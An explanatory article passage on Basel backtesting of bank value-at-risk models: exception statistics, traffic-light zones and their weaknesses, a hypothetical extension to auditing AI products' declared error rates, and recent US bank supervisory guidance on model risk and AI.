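If each day is independent of the others, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is:

P(k) = [250! / (k! (250 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here p is the true share of days on which losses exceed the model's figure. For an accurate model, p is 0.01, and the probability of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The table gives the total probability for each zone, using figures from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

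| True failure rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model therefore falls in the yellow or red zone in about one year out of nine. A model that fails twice as often as stated has a 44% chance of avoiding those zones in a given year, and a 19% chance of avoiding them two years in a row.

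Moving the boundary reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If supervisors acted at three exceptions, they would miss only 12% of the models with a 2% failure rate, but would wrongly flag 46% of the accurate ones. If they waited for seven, they would wrongly flag only 1.4% of the accurate models, but would miss 76% of those with a 2% failure rate. The committee rejected a single boundary for this reason. With three zones, a bank can contest the small increase in required capital that follows weak evidence, but it practically can't contest the large increase that follows overwhelming evidence.

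A supervisor could hardly detect a flaw as slight as Model B's in a risk model. If the model's failure rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, it would reach the yellow or red zone in 14% of years, compared with 11% for an accurate model. The supervisor would need about 63,000 trading days of data, or 250 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Criticisms of the rule

The committee conceded from the start that the test has little power to tell accurate models from inaccurate ones. It accepted this weakness because the alternatives were to rely only on supervisors' judgement or to give banks no incentive at all. That argument is reasonable for large errors, which the test usually catches, but weak for small ones.

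Backtesting is also slow. Suppose a model's failure rate doubles on 1 January. At the end of June, half of the 12-month count still comes from before the change, and the model would have only about a one-in-three chance of being in the yellow or red zone. If the bank then repairs the model, the old exceptions can stay in the count for up to a year. A shorter period would reveal changes sooner but contain even fewer exceptions. The committee balanced these aims by using a full year of data with a new count each quarter.

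The count of exceptions ignores the size of the losses, so a loss that exceeds the value-at-risk figure by one dollar counts the same as one that exceeds it by $500 million. Supervisors can consider size when deciding how to respond in the yellow zone. The current rules also base capital on *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst days, although they still count exceptions against value-at-risk.

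Another criticism is that banks can avoid exceptions by overstating their risks. In 2008 the economists Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang reported that six large Canadian banks had only two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when accurate figures should have produced about 74. But overstating is expensive, because a figure that is 15% too high raises the capital requirement by 15%. Penalties for an accurate model raise it by less than 2% on average over the years, so a bank would overstate its risks just to avoid exceptions only if it placed a very high value on being left alone by its supervisors. Overstating risks is also safer for depositors and taxpayers than understating them.

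A bank may still need slightly less capital if its model understates risk. Suppose a bank with an accurate model needs $100 million in the green zone. Bad luck would occasionally raise its requirement, bringing the average to about $102 million. If the bank used a model with a 2% failure rate, it would start from about $88 million, and the increases would bring the average to about $98 million. (This assumes that daily results follow the bell curve and that the estimate used for capital is too low by the same proportion.) The increases remove most of the advantage but not all of it, so supervisors also need the power to demand improvements or forbid the use of the model.

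The current rules add tests for each trading desk, the unit that trades a particular kind of investment. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level, the bank must use the standard formula for all that desk's positions. The committee's probabilities imply that a desk with exceptions on 5% of days, rather than the intended 1%, would stay within this limit about half the time. However, the desk also faces a limit of 30 exceptions against a less extreme loss figure.

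A further test compares the daily profits and losses implied by the desk's risk model with those from the bank's main pricing systems. Because it uses all 250 days, not just the worst few, it can reveal a poor model that has not yet had many exceptions. A desk that fails badly also goes back to the standard formula, whether or not anyone has established why its model was poor. It can return to its own model only after it gets good results on this test and meets the limits on exceptions over the previous 12 months.

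### An illustration: 250 graded tasks

No AI law works like this, but in theory the design would be easy to apply to AI. A provider would declare its product's error rate, say 20% of tasks. Each year an independent examiner would grade the product's answers on a random sample of real tasks. The examiner would raise an alarm if there were so many errors that a provider whose declared rate was accurate would reach that number no more than about 5% of the time.

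Over 250 tasks, an honest provider would make 50 errors on average, and 61 or more would trigger the alarm. A provider that had quietly switched to Model B, whose true error rate is 22%, would average 55 errors and go undetected four times out of five.

The examiner can calculate how many tasks, n, are needed for an 80% chance of detection:

n = [(1.64 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84 × √(0.22 × 0.78)) / 0.02]² ≈ 2,500

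The 1.64 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection, and the 0.02 is the gap between the two error rates. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

| Graded tasks | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of catching Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 61 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 222 | 45% |
| 2,500 | 534 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | Over 99.9% |

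A busy AI product may handle 2,500 tasks in minutes, whereas a bank needs ten years to accumulate that many trading days. So an AI regulator could detect much smaller declines in performance than a bank supervisor can, if someone pays for the tasks to be graded. As with pooled tests, the regulator will need more tasks if errors on different tasks are correlated.

A 5% rate of false alarms would still be a nuisance, because if 100 honest providers each took the test once a year, about five would fail by chance. Zones would help here too, since the examiner could grade a second sample after a borderline result and reserve serious consequences for results that were very unlikely to occur by chance.

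### What the transfer would need

The provider must first declare an expected error rate, and declaring a higher rate must cost it more. Otherwise it could declare 25%, and Model B would almost never trigger the alarm. The accuracy declared for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act has the same weakness. A bank that declares more risk has to hold more capital, and a law could similarly require the provider to set aside money for each expected error. At five cents per error and 100 million tasks, declaring 20% would tie up $1 million and declaring 25% would tie up $1.25 million. The provider of a general-purpose model would have to declare a separate rate for each major use.

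The tasks must come from a random sample that the provider doesn't control. Banks can't choose which trading days count, and under the current Basel rules a day with a missing figure counts as an exception. If missing records counted as errors for AI too, a provider would gain nothing by losing the records that show its model's mistakes.

Even a random sample of tasks can mislead if customers start bringing harder ones. Banks have a similar problem because trades made during the day affect their results but not the risk model's figure. They therefore count exceptions twice, once using their actual results and once using the results they would have had had they kept the previous day's positions, and the larger count determines the zone. An examiner could similarly grade both real tasks and a set of tasks that stays the same from year to year, as long as that set is kept secret.

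Grading would probably be the hardest part. A bank's trading loss is an accounting figure, so there is fairly little to dispute, but someone has to judge whether an AI system's legal summary is correct. If the graders wrongly marked just 2.5% of correct answers as errors, an honest provider's measured error rate would rise from 20% to 22%, the same as Model B's true rate. Graders should therefore not work for the provider or its competitors, and the examiner should have some answers graded twice.

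The consequence also has to work when nobody can repair the model. Suppose the law required people to check a random one in eleven of Model B's answers before anyone used them. If they corrected every error they saw, the remaining error rate would be 22% × 10/11 = 20%, the declared rate. Like the extra capital, this restores the promised standard without changing the model. It also gives the provider a reason to improve the model, since paying people to check answers is expensive.

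### US guidance and generative AI

Basel backtesting covers only models of trading losses. Banks also use models to approve loans, detect fraud and answer customers. US supervisors oversee those models mostly through general guidance.

On 17 April 2026, the main federal bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, describes the new guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance covers testing, validation and monitoring, including comparisons of a model's outputs with actual outcomes. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is unenforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

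The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to assess the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one, because shared data, methods or assumptions can harm several models at once. This advice would be useful to a bank that ran several tools on Model B, but the guidance does not apply if Model B is a generative model.

Banks are still responsible for the tools that the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that supervisors' general expectations about risk management still apply to these tools. The supervisors also promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, but had apparently not done so by early December.

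The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, for examining how banks use AI in ordinary business. The OCC uses "super intelligence" as its new term for what federal law calls artificial intelligence, and the framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The OCC suggests that banks use stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

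According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that banks may monitor average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm, and may set thresholds for reporting problems to managers. An examiner could therefore reasonably ask a bank whether its fraud detection became less accurate when it switched to Model B. But the framework creates no enforceable standards, so a bank that had never measured the change would not be breaking any rule in it.
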